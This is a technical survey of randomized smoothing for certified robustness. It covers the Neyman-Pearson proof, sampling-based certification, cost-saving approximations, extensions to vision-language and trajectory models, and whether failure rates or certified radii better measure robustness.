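Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind, and Li and colleagues had improved it, but both versions certified smaller radii. The theorem holds for any base classifier, however large, and a tester needs only the classifier's outputs. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

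### Why no small change can alter the vote

The two-label proof finds the worst possible base classifier. Suppose f returns label A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker then moves the input to x + δ. The proof must show how far A's share can fall.

Each possible noisy image has one probability density under the old noise, centered on x, and another under the new noise, centered on x + δ. The worst classifier labels as A the set of images that has total probability p_A under the old noise and the lowest possible probability under the new noise. This set contains the images with the lowest ratios of new density to old density, with just enough of them included to bring its old probability to p_A. Replacing some of them with images that have a higher ratio, while keeping the old probability at p_A, would raise the probability of A under the new noise. This is the argument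 of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful test of one hypothesis against another.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²))

It depends on z only through the component of z − x along δ. The images with the lowest ratios are therefore all those on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Noise along δ is normal with standard deviation σ, so the near side has probability p_A when the boundary is σΦ^(−1)(p_A) from x. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by |δ|, and A's share falls to

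Φ(Φ^(−1)(p_A) − |δ|/σ)

Label A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true when |δ| is less than σΦ^(−1)(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same p_A gives A at least as large a share.

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A's guaranteed minimum share of the predictions under noise is about 91% after a change of length 0.5, about 63% after a change of length 1.0, and one half at the certified radius.

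R is the largest radius that p_A alone can guarantee, because the worst-case classifier exists. It is the flat-boundary example used throughout to check the estimation methods. The failure rate there was 0.00135, so p_A is 0.99865 and R is 3σ, exactly the distance to the nearest failure point. The certificate is the first-order reliability estimate, p ≈ Φ(−β), solved for β.

### How a system certifies an input

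Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by direct sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run it on a fresh batch, usually 100,000, and count how many copies get that label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p_A, usually with a permitted error of 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the label and the radius that follows from the limit. Otherwise abstain.

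The second batch must be fresh because the limit is valid only for a label fixed in advance. A tester who used the same counts to pick the winning label and compute the limit would tend to pick labels that came up unusually often by chance. If the first batch yields the wrong label, the procedure will almost always abstain in step 4, because a label that loses the vote has a probability of at most one half.

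The chance of reporting a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% for each image separately. Someone who certified 50,000 images could therefore expect up to 50 wrong radii.

With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a typical batch of 100,000 noisy copies has 99,000 in agreement, and the certified radius is 1.145 instead of the true 1.163. A batch of 1,000 with 990 in agreement gives a certified radius of 0.99. For an input like this, taking a hundred times as many samples increases the certified radius by only 16%.

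The shortage of samples matters more when the base classifier is almost never wrong under noise. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), so the other labels could still have a combined probability of about 6.9/n. That puts a ceiling on the radius that anyone can certify:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
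| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.41 |

Taking ten times as many samples makes the remaining probability ten times smaller, but it moves the boundary only a little farther out because the tail of a normal curve falls so steeply. Doubling the ceiling from 1.91 to 3.81 would take more than 500 trillion samples. Splitting estimates small probabilities with far fewer runs, but Cohen and colleagues chose not to use Webb and colleagues' version because it appeared to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

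A larger σ also raises the ceiling, at the cost of accuracy, because stronger noise hides more of the image.

Answering without a certificate takes much less computation. The system can classify 100 noisy copies of the input and return the most common label, or abstain if that label's lead is not statistically significant. On ImageNet this took 0.15 seconds per image, and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions, because a change just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie without changing the most common label.

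### Results on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, measured on a sample of 500 images. At the time, no other kind of certified defense worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

These are small changes to an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ImageNet input has about 150,000 of them. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole image shifts each value by a third of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. A change of the same length spread evenly over only 1,000 values shifts each by about four levels. The random noise is much larger, with a typical noise vector having a length of 97 at σ = 0.25.

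The base classifier must classify images accurately despite that noise, so developers usually train it on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary smoothing on ImageNet with and without this training in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.4% with noise training and 0.2% without it. Another option is to remove the noise before classification. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy and a large vision transformer to classify the result, and reached a certified accuracy of 51.6%.

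Progress since 2019 has been moderate. UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise, reached 58.9% at a radius of 0.5 in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Smoothing still certifies more than methods that derive a guarantee from the structure of the network. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, the best structural method certified 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, while smoothing certified 56.1% with a standard ResNet-50. However, the structural methods need only one run per image, and their certificates have no chance of being wrong.

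Computation is the main obstacle to using smoothing in practice. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours.

### Getting more from the same samples

A tester often needs to know only whether an input is robust at one particular radius, and that can take very few noisy copies of the input. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A above Φ(1), or 0.841. Forty copies are enough if they all get the same prediction. But the tester doesn't know in advance how many copies an input will need, and stopping whenever the result looks good invalidates an ordinary confidence limit.

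Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give a limit after every sample while keeping the chance that any limit is wrong below the permitted error. In one version, an imaginary gambler tests each candidate value of p_A by betting on successive results at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 1,000-fold is at most 1 in 1,000. The tester can therefore check after every sample and reject any candidate at which the gambler would have made that much. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 531 samples to settle a radius of 0.5 and about 2,100 to settle a radius of 2. The guarantee is the same as in the standard procedure.

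The Clopper–Pearson limit can be tightened slightly. Voráček draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between the limits for neighboring counts, which brings the error rate to exactly the permitted level. If all n samples agree, the limit becomes (0.001/W)^(1/n). With W = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises only from 1.906 to 1.919. Because W is random, two testers with identical counts can report different radii. If W is below 0.001, the reported radius is infinite, which uses up the permitted 0.1% error.

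The usual shortcut of merging all the rival labels into one loses useful information when there are many of them. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.45 and no other label exceeds 0.10. The simple formula gives no radius because p_A is below one half, but the full formula gives 0.29 at σ = 0.5. The full formula requires bounds on several probabilities. The safe way to get them is to divide the permitted error among all the labels, which on ImageNet means computing 1,000 very cautious bounds.

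Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use the first small batch to sort the labels into a few groups, typically three to five, and divide the error among the groups. An upper limit on a group's total probability also holds for every label in it, so the guarantee remains valid. They show by counterexample that dividing the error by two, as some earlier work did, is not enough.

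Their second proposal has a weaker basis. If the base classifier's output changes only gradually near an input, the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond R, but showing this requires an upper bound on how steeply the output can change. Delattre and colleagues estimate the steepness with a gradient search, which may miss the steepest point, and they present the resulting radii as an approximation rather than a guarantee. For one ResNet-110, the search found a steepness of 19, while multiplying the layers' individual bounds gave a provable bound of about 10 billion.

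More samples only measure p_A more precisely, whereas a better base classifier raises p_A itself. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the logits of several networks that differ only in their random training seeds. If the networks' responses to the noise have a correlation of ζ, averaging k of them multiplies the variance of those responses by

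(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

Suppose one network's margin between the right label and the only competing label is normally distributed under noise, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Then p_A = Φ(2), and the radius is 2σ. Averaging ten such networks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their margins, lowers the standard deviation to 0.74 and raises the radius to 2.7σ. Averaging would not increase the radius if the networks all made the same mistakes under noise.

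In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. The theorem applies unchanged because an ensemble is itself a base classifier. Each noisy copy takes several network runs, but Horváth and colleagues avoid much of the extra computation. They run the full ensemble only when the first few members disagree, and they test a preset radius in stages, moving to a larger batch only if a smaller one is inconclusive. They divide the permitted error among the stages to keep the guarantee valid. The staged testing cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55.

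### Replacing the samples with an approximation

Larger savings come from not sampling the base classifier at all when an input arrives, and these methods change what the certificate means.

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing runs the network once. It treats the network's internal features as linear near the input, calculates how Gaussian noise would spread through them to the logits, and converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes little computation, and applies the Clopper–Pearson limit to them. Certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a low-power computer, certifying one prediction of a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

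Lin and colleagues describe the certificates as formally valid, but the confidence limit accounts only for error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. If the linear approximation is wrong, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Their theory bounds the error from the last step, which converts a Gaussian to a Dirichlet distribution, but not the error from treating the network as linear.

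Their results suggest that this error is large. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their method certified 85.4% of images at radius zero for a ResNet-110 trained without noise, while ordinary smoothing without noise training certified 8.4%. Certification at radius zero requires only that the correct label receive more than half the votes, and ordinary smoothing estimates that share very accurately with 100,000 samples. If both figures describe the same kind of network, as the experimental description implies, then most of their method's additional certificates do not hold for the smoothed classifier.

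*RRISE*, by Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), trains a second network to predict the vote. The researchers run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image, record the share of votes for each label, and train the second network to output those shares from the clean image. On a separate set of images, they measure how far its top prediction exceeds a lower limit on the real share, and choose an offset d that covers most of the errors. If q_A is the predicted top share for a new image, the certified radius is

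σΦ^(−1)(q_A − d)

One run of the second network replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier. On four image datasets, the share of images both correctly labeled and certified with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary sampling. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method yields a net saving only after it has certified about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

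The guarantee is weaker in two ways. It holds on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so the radius may be too large far more often for some kinds of image than for others. Park and colleagues also set the permitted error at 25%, rather than the usual 0.1%, for both their method and ordinary sampling in their main comparison.

Attacks are a further problem for RRISE. Its calibration assumes that the image is a typical draw from the data, and an image altered by an attacker is not. Its second network is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker might be able to make it output a high vote share that the base classifier would not produce. Standard certification still works on an altered image, because it samples around that image.

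Zargarbashi and colleagues account for altered images explicitly. Their proxy certificate approves an input when the model's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. It guarantees that at most a fraction α of future inputs, usually 5%, will be approved after an attacker has changed their label. The guarantee covers every change up to a chosen radius r.

To set the threshold, the tester runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabeled images. Only images that fail it can lead to a false approval, so the tester raises the threshold until few noisy copies of those images pass. The target has to be stricter than α, because an attacker can make approval more likely. The smoothing proof gives the adjustment:

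stricter target = Φ(Φ^(−1)(α) − r/σ)

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5, and 0.08% for 0.75. To reach 0.08%, the basic method would need about 1,200 calibration images even if no uncertified image passed. The experiments used at most 500, so the basic method has no results at a radius of 0.75.

The table compares the proxy with ordinary smoothing for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

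| Radius | Certified accuracy, ordinary smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | False approvals, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

Approval takes one run, compared with 1,950 for ordinary certification. Choosing the label still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. A more cautious option runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve. At a radius of 0.14, this approved 72% of images, slightly more than ordinary smoothing, and took 829 runs per image.

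The 5% limit is an average over all inputs and possible calibration sets, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher for particular classes. The limit is also a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. If the system approves 56% of inputs, as the proxy alone did at 0.14, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as monitoring or auditing large datasets, where a few wrong approvals do little harm.

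### Models that do not return a label

Randomized smoothing counts how often each output occurs, but a model that writes text may never give the same reply twice. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge, usually another language model, that sorts the replies into a few classes. The classes might be harmful and harmless, the possible commands to a robot, or groups of replies with the same meaning. The system adds noise to the image, keeps the text prompt fixed, and counts the replies in each class. If "harmless" has the majority, the certificate guarantees that no small change to the image can give "harmful" the majority, but it does not cover changes to the text.

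The judge makes mistakes, so the observed share q differs from the true share p. If the judge mislabels both classes at the same rate ε, then

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. Because the correction raises the share, a tester who overestimates the judge's error rate will certify too large a radius. Seferis and colleagues show that using q without the correction is safe whenever ε is below one half.

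That result depends on the two error rates being equal. Suppose only 40% of replies are harmless, and the judge recognizes all of those but also passes 30% of the harmful ones. It then labels 58% of replies harmless, so the system certifies that most replies are harmless when most are harmful, even though the judge's overall error rate is only 18%. A judge that misses harmful replies more often than it raises false alarms therefore needs a separate correction for each kind of error.

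Smoothing can also protect text if the noise edits words instead of pixels. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The certified accuracy was 84.7% against one inserted token and 38.2% against four.

Averaging can give misleading results when a model predicts a number or a path. A car waiting to turn left may go before the oncoming vehicle or after it, and the average of the two paths matches neither. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) group the outputs under noise into clusters, discard outliers and average within each cluster. The smoothed model then outputs one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size.

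Because there is no single answer to hold constant, the guarantee is a minimum probability that the output lands in a stated set of regions, for every input change up to a given length. The calculation starts with the same shift as the label proof. If a region contains 95% of the base model's outputs under noise, it still contains at least 87% after the input changes by half a noise standard deviation. Further steps combine the clusters, and the bound can loosen as the number of clusters grows.

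Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on 200 situations from a driving simulator. A car used the smoothed prediction to decide whether to go, and a decision to go counted as risky if the other driver went too. The rate of risky decisions was 2.5% with clusters, 7.5% with a plain average and 16.5% with an average that discards outliers. They also tested a drone that had to pass obstacles on one side or the other. In one simulation of 100 flights, the original controller crashed 36 times. Averaging without clusters steered the drone toward the obstacles between the two routes and led to 41 crashes, while the clustered version crashed 10 times. The guarantee applies to each command, so it does not bound the chance of a crash over a whole flight.

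## Whether a failure rate or a certified radius is the better measure of robustness

A failure rate and a certified radius both come from p, the share of noisy copies that the base classifier mislabels. The failure rate is p itself. A developer who uses randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ converts p into a radius of σΦ^(−1)(1 − p), and then deploys the smoothed classifier instead of the original.

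### Two meanings of smoothing

The word "smoothing" refers to two operations. Conditioning smooths an estimator and leaves the model's answers alone, while randomized smoothing changes the answers. If a two-label base classifier is right on a clean image but wrong on 60% of its noisy copies, the smoothed classifier gets the clean image wrong. Randomized smoothing can also correct an error, as when the base classifier is wrong on the clean image but on only 40% of the copies.

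In their 2019 paper on training with noise, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish a metric for the original classifier from an operation that produces a new one. Randomized smoothing made their own classifiers more robust to attacks, but it did not reduce the share of noisy images the classifiers mislabeled, and usually increased it slightly.

The table compares randomized smoothing with two ways of estimating a failure rate.

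| | Direct sampling | Preintegration | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object described | The model as it stands | The model as it stands | A new classifier that takes a vote |
| Noise distribution | Any that the tester can sample, ideally the one met in use | One with a variable that the tester can integrate out, usually Gaussian | Usually Gaussian, chosen to suit the proof |
| Guarantee | A confidence limit on p under that noise | An unbiased estimate of p if the tester finds every crossing | No change shorter than the radius alters the answer, with a 0.1% chance of error per input |
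| Access needed | Pass or fail for each run | Runs at chosen points, preferably with a score | Labels, and control over what goes into service |
| Cost | About 100/p runs for a 10% error | Several runs per line; the number of lines depends on the direction | About 100,000 runs per certificate, and many runs for each answer in use |
| Effect of a rare failure | Adds to p, but a small sample usually misses it | Adds its probability on every line that crosses it | The vote overrules it, and the radius shrinks slightly |

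A tester can measure a smoothed classifier's failure rate by adding noise to the input before the classifier adds its own for the vote. That rate is zero if the classifier's answer on the original input is right and every perturbation is shorter than the certified radius. Even slight noise can reach that radius. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255 has a length of about 1.5, which is the certified radius for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.00135.

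### One failure rate, three failure regions

Suppose a base classifier with two labels fails on 0.135% of the noisy copies of a 784-pixel image. If the developer knows this rate exactly, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 3σ. With an estimate based on 135 failures in 100,000 copies, the Clopper–Pearson limit reduces the radius to 2.92σ. The three failure regions below give the same failure rate and radius, but the models behave very differently.

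| Where the base classifier fails | Nearest failure of the base classifier | Smallest change that alters the smoothed answer | Failure rate of the smoothed classifier under the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond a flat boundary | 3σ | 3σ | 0.135% |
| Beyond the same boundary, and in a tiny ball beside the input | 0.1σ | 3σ | 0.135% |
| Everywhere outside a large ball centered on the input | 30.1σ | 11.2σ | Nearly 100% |

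With a flat boundary, smoothing makes no difference. The vote ties exactly on the boundary, so the base and smoothed classifiers agree everywhere.

In the second row, the extra failures fill a ball of radius 0.1σ whose near edge is 0.1σ from the input. In 784 dimensions, a noisy copy lands in that ball with a probability below 10^(−1,700), so no sampling method that starts from the noise will find it and no failure-rate estimate will reflect it. An attacker with access to the network's gradients might find it. The smoothed classifier is safe from this attack because almost none of the noisy copies that vote on its output land in the ball.

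The third row shows the opposite problem. The base classifier fails only outside a ball of radius 30.1σ around the input, about ten times the certified radius. A typical noise vector is 28σ long, and only 0.135% of the noisy copies fall outside the ball. But the smoothed classifier adds its own noise to the attacker's change, and in high dimensions the squared lengths nearly add (11.2² + 28² ≈ 30.1²). A change of 11.2σ therefore sends half the copies outside the ball. Ordinary noise is much longer than that, so the smoothed classifier fails on almost every noisy input. Here smoothing makes the model worse by both measures, even though the certificate is valid.

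### Failures close to the noisy copies

Although p does not determine how far the original input is from a failure, it does limit how far the noisy copies can be from one. The limit comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The older isoperimetric inequality concerns shapes in the plane: of all shapes with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. For Gaussian noise, the corresponding shape is everything beyond a flat boundary. Of all failure regions with probability p, this one gains the least probability when it expands by a distance t in every direction. For a region of any shape,

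P(a noisy copy is within t of a failure) ≥ Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) + t/σ)

For p = 0.00135, Φ^(−1)(p) is −3, which gives:

| Distance t | Noisy copies within t of a failure, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135% |
| σ | 2.3% |
| 2σ | 16% |
| 3σ | 50% |
| 4σ | 84% |

At least half the noisy copies are therefore within 3σ of a base-classifier failure. The smoothing theorem contains almost the same expression. If an attacker moves the input by a distance t in one direction, the failure rate under noise rises to at most Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) + t/σ). Expanding the failure region by t in every direction raises its probability to at least that value. A failure region with a flat boundary can reach both bounds, which is why 3σ appears in each result.

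Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the inequality to argue that small adversarial changes should be expected, because any model that makes errors in noise must have errors close to most noisy images. Moving those errors farther away requires a very low failure rate p. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy can be more than 0.5 from the nearest failure only if p is below 0.0000003, and more than 1.0 away only if p is below 10^(−23).

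This argument is rigorous for the noisy copies but not for the clean image. In the third row of the earlier table, a typical noisy copy is 2.1σ from a failure, while the clean image is 30.1σ from one.

### How closely real networks match the flat case

For clean images, Ford and colleagues rely on experiments. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then searched for the nearest failure with a PGD attack. If the boundary were flat, that failure would be at 2.33 times the noise level. Most images came close to this prediction on networks trained with and without noise, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its failures were farther away than predicted. An attack can miss the nearest failure, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

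For networks like these, a failure rate large enough to measure gives a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest failure. It also makes claims of security easy to check. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that had seemed to resist attacks only because they hid the gradients that attackers use. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts about all of them.

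A failure rate and a certified radius can rank networks in opposite orders. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network was more robust to small pixel changes than an ordinary one, but under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 it labeled only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can remove small changes by rounding each pixel, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

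### Why random noise is milder than a chosen attack

A model can pass on nearly all noisy copies of an input and still fail on a point very close to it, because a random vector in many dimensions points almost entirely in harmless directions. With d dimensions and a flat boundary, only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along the direction that leads to failure. An attacker can make the whole change in that direction, so random noise has to be about √d times as long to have a similar effect.

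Ford and colleagues give an example for CIFAR-10 images, which each have 3,072 values. If a linear model fails on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest input it fails on is 0.23 away from the original image. The typical noise vector has a length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule also holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also studied an attacker who picks the best change within a random m-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. With control over only 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be about ten times as long as the best possible attack.

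Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four image networks, with subspaces as small as 1% of the input dimensions. The average length needed was within 10% of the prediction in every case. The theory is less well supported for purely random noise, where m = 1, because the curvature limit becomes stricter as m shrinks. For an ImageNet photograph, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Their curvature estimates for one of the networks met the limit when m was about 0.1% of d.

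Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, set one constant using a linear MNIST classifier, then used it to predict how much random noise would make VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, fail 1.5% of the time. Their predictions were accurate for several kinds of noise on 200 images. They also correctly predicted that rounding each color value to one of eight levels would leave most labels unchanged, although it visibly degrades the picture.

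For noise that shifts each pixel by a random amount up to a limit, the gap is similar. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 with normally distributed weights, an attack that shifts every pixel by the full limit moves the score by about 77 times the score's standard deviation under random noise. If the attack needs only a twentieth of the limit to succeed, the boundary is 3.8 standard deviations away, and random noise causes a failure about once in 16,000 tries. This helps explain how a PGD attack can break nearly every image in a test set while uniform noise of the same maximum size breaks under 1% of noisy copies.

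The √d advantage depends on the noise being equally likely to point in any direction. Franceschi and colleagues point out that if a classifier uses only one pixel, uniform noise is as damaging as an attack of the same maximum size. For Gaussian noise, the advantage depends on how much of the variance lies along the direction that leads to failure. If that share is 1%, random noise needs to be only about ten times as long as an attack to cause a failure, whatever the number of dimensions.

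Many real disturbances, such as fog and low contrast, change all the pixels together, so they vary in only a few directions. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training helped greatly with noise but cut accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Neither a failure rate for independent pixel noise nor a certificate for small changes would have revealed that drop.

### The case for a failure rate

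Supporters of failure rates base their case on what users need. Webb and colleagues argued that most applications can tolerate some risk, and give the example of a network that recognizes objects in front of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, or to prove that it is, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the risk of failure is low enough to sell the car.

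Wang and colleagues add that a worst-case measure can favor a model that fails more often in practice. Suppose one medical-imaging network resists every small change on 80% of scans but often fails under ordinary scanner noise on the other 20%. Another is right on 95% of noisy scans overall, but small adversarial changes can make it fail on many of them. Hospitals would misdiagnose fewer patients with the second network, although it scores worse on the worst-case measure.

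Their CIFAR-10 networks showed a milder version of this pattern. Under noise, the noise-trained network beat the adversarially trained one by about four points. Both were right on essentially all noisy copies of more than 80% of the images. On each of the remaining images, the adversarially trained network was almost always right or almost always wrong, while the noise-trained network was right on some copies of many of them.

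Robustness to attacks also carries over poorly from training images to new ones. Under a PGD attack, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 67.3% of training images but only 40.1% of test images. On clean and noisy images, the gap was never more than about eight points.

An average failure rate can hide a serious weakness. A network that fails on every noisy copy of 5% of images has the same average failure rate as one that fails on 5% of the noisy copies of every image. An attacker who can choose the image will pick one on which the first network always fails. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary. The distance to the closest failure may then matter more than how common failures are. Failures may even have zero total probability under the perturbation distribution, in which case no amount of sampling would find one.

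### What a certificate leaves unprotected

A certified radius covers every change up to a stated length, including those that attackers have not yet invented. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this still falls far short of security. They mainly object that a certificate shows how far an input is from a change of label, not whether the label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label, with 75% of the vote, would have a radius of 0.67σ everywhere. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong label.

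An operator doesn't need to know whether an image was attacked if attackers can change it by a distance of at most r and the image that arrives has a certified radius greater than r. The original image must then lie within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. That label may still be wrong, but only if the classifier would also have mislabeled the original.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate guarantees the model's answer won't change if an attacker stays within a known limit, but they doubt that real attackers do. A certificate that limits the length of a change gives little protection against someone who alters every pixel slightly. Changing every value in an ImageNet photograph by 8/255 produces a change of length about 12, and Cohen and colleagues could certify few images even at a radius of 3. Rotating or shifting a picture can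 produce a much longer change without looking suspicious.

Publishing the radius can also help attackers, since it shows them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other precautions.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the partial protection of a certificate can improve security, but think that a false sense of safety may outweigh the benefit. They do not measure how often this happens. Their concern is about how people present and use certificates, and it applies equally to a failure rate published without its perturbation distribution.

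Mu and Lim object that no finite sample can verify that an image's failure rate is below a threshold; it can only support the claim at some confidence level. The same is true of a certified radius from randomized smoothing, which depends on a confidence limit for p. If the confidence limits hold, the failure-rate claim covers one noise distribution, while the certificate covers every change within the radius.

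### Random tests and worst cases in simulated hardware

*Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far random testing can fall short of the worst case, using simulations of neural networks that run partly on optical hardware. Each device has 32 physical settings, such as the alignment of a lens, that can vary within a tolerance. The study perturbed the hardware and kept the inputs clean.

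For each of 120 trained models, Roy and colleagues compared the largest error among random devices with the error of a device found by deliberate search. The searched device's error was 1.08 to 3.10 times the largest among 200 random devices, and 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest among 1,000. Some of this difference could come from the search using more evaluations (16,256). But when they gave uniform random sampling the same number of evaluations on 24 of the models, the searched device's error was still 1.21 to 2.26 times the largest random error.

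High dimension accounts for at least part of a gap like this. If 32 settings contributed equally to a total error, the worst combination would put all of them at their harmful extremes. Among 1,000 devices with uniformly random settings, the largest total error would be only about a third of that worst case. The real errors are not simple sums, but a random draw is still unlikely to combine many harmful settings, for the same reason.

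Random testing still showed how rare bad devices are. None of the 1,000 random devices was as bad as the one found by search, so at most 0.37% of devices drawn this way would be. For 11 models of a heat exchanger, no random device had an error above 1% in average pressure, but a search found one that did. Whether a manufacturer should worry depends on how the settings vary in production. Roy and colleagues argue that a finished device has fixed settings that are unknown rather than random. A badly aligned lens would affect every calculation on that device.

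A search shows only that the worst error is at least as large as the largest one it found. Roy and colleagues also tried to compute a rigorous upper bound for two models. When they shrank all the tolerances to 0.5% of their full size or less, the bound was within 9% of the largest error found. At the full tolerances, it was at least 600 million times too large to be informative. They recommend using random tests to estimate how often errors exceed a threshold and a search to see how large errors can get. Their tolerances were representative values rather than measurements of real devices, so the gap may differ in actual hardware.

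### Measures between the average and the worst case

Some researchers prefer an intermediate standard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for robustness to most perturbations rather than all, and compares this to control theory, where engineers often design a system to work with high probability instead of in every case. Wang and colleagues, who search for the least favorable noise distribution, cite work by Rice and others that defines a continuous range of measures from the average to the worst case.

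These measures give more weight to the perturbations a model handles worst, but they don't protect it against an attacker unless they are nearly worst-case measures. Robey and colleagues' network, for example, withstood nearly all random perturbations of most images but almost no PGD attacks.

### Evidence about deployment that would decide

The choice depends mainly on whether someone chooses the perturbations on purpose. If sensor noise, weather or compression causes them, a failure rate under a realistic distribution predicts how many errors users will see. If someone profits from a wrong answer and can alter the input, the distance to the nearest failure matters more. A spam filter clearly faces such people. A camera that inspects parts inside a factory probably doesn't, but an operator should check who can place objects in front of it.

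Records of past failures can help distinguish random noise from deliberate attacks if the operator can recover the undisturbed input and measure how long the change was. With a flat boundary 3σ away in 784 dimensions, random changes that cause failures are about 28σ long, while an efficient attack needs a change only slightly longer than 3σ. A cluster of failures with unusually short changes would suggest deliberate attacks or a natural disturbance that points toward the boundary. In either case, a failure rate for independent pixel noise would be the wrong measure.

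The better measure also depends on the attacker's abilities. Someone who can only submit randomly altered copies needs an average of 741 tries when p is 0.00135, so the failure rate directly measures the difficulty of the attack, and limiting repeated submissions would help. Someone who can compute gradients may need only a few dozen runs on a private copy of the model. To justify relying on a certificate, the operator needs evidence that realistic attacks stay within the certified radius. Tests in which specialists try to fool the system with stickers, rotations and edited files would show how often attacks fall outside that radius.

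Operators also need to know whether failures repeat. If noise affects each camera frame independently, a car that misreads one frame in 1,000 can correct itself on the next. A scratch on the lens disturbs every frame in the same way, so averaging over frames doesn't remove the effect. The relevant failure rate is then the share of cars with a harmful scratch, which the operator would have to estimate by sampling cars rather than frames.

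A certificate is relevant only if the operator deploys the smoothed classifier and can afford the extra runs for each answer.

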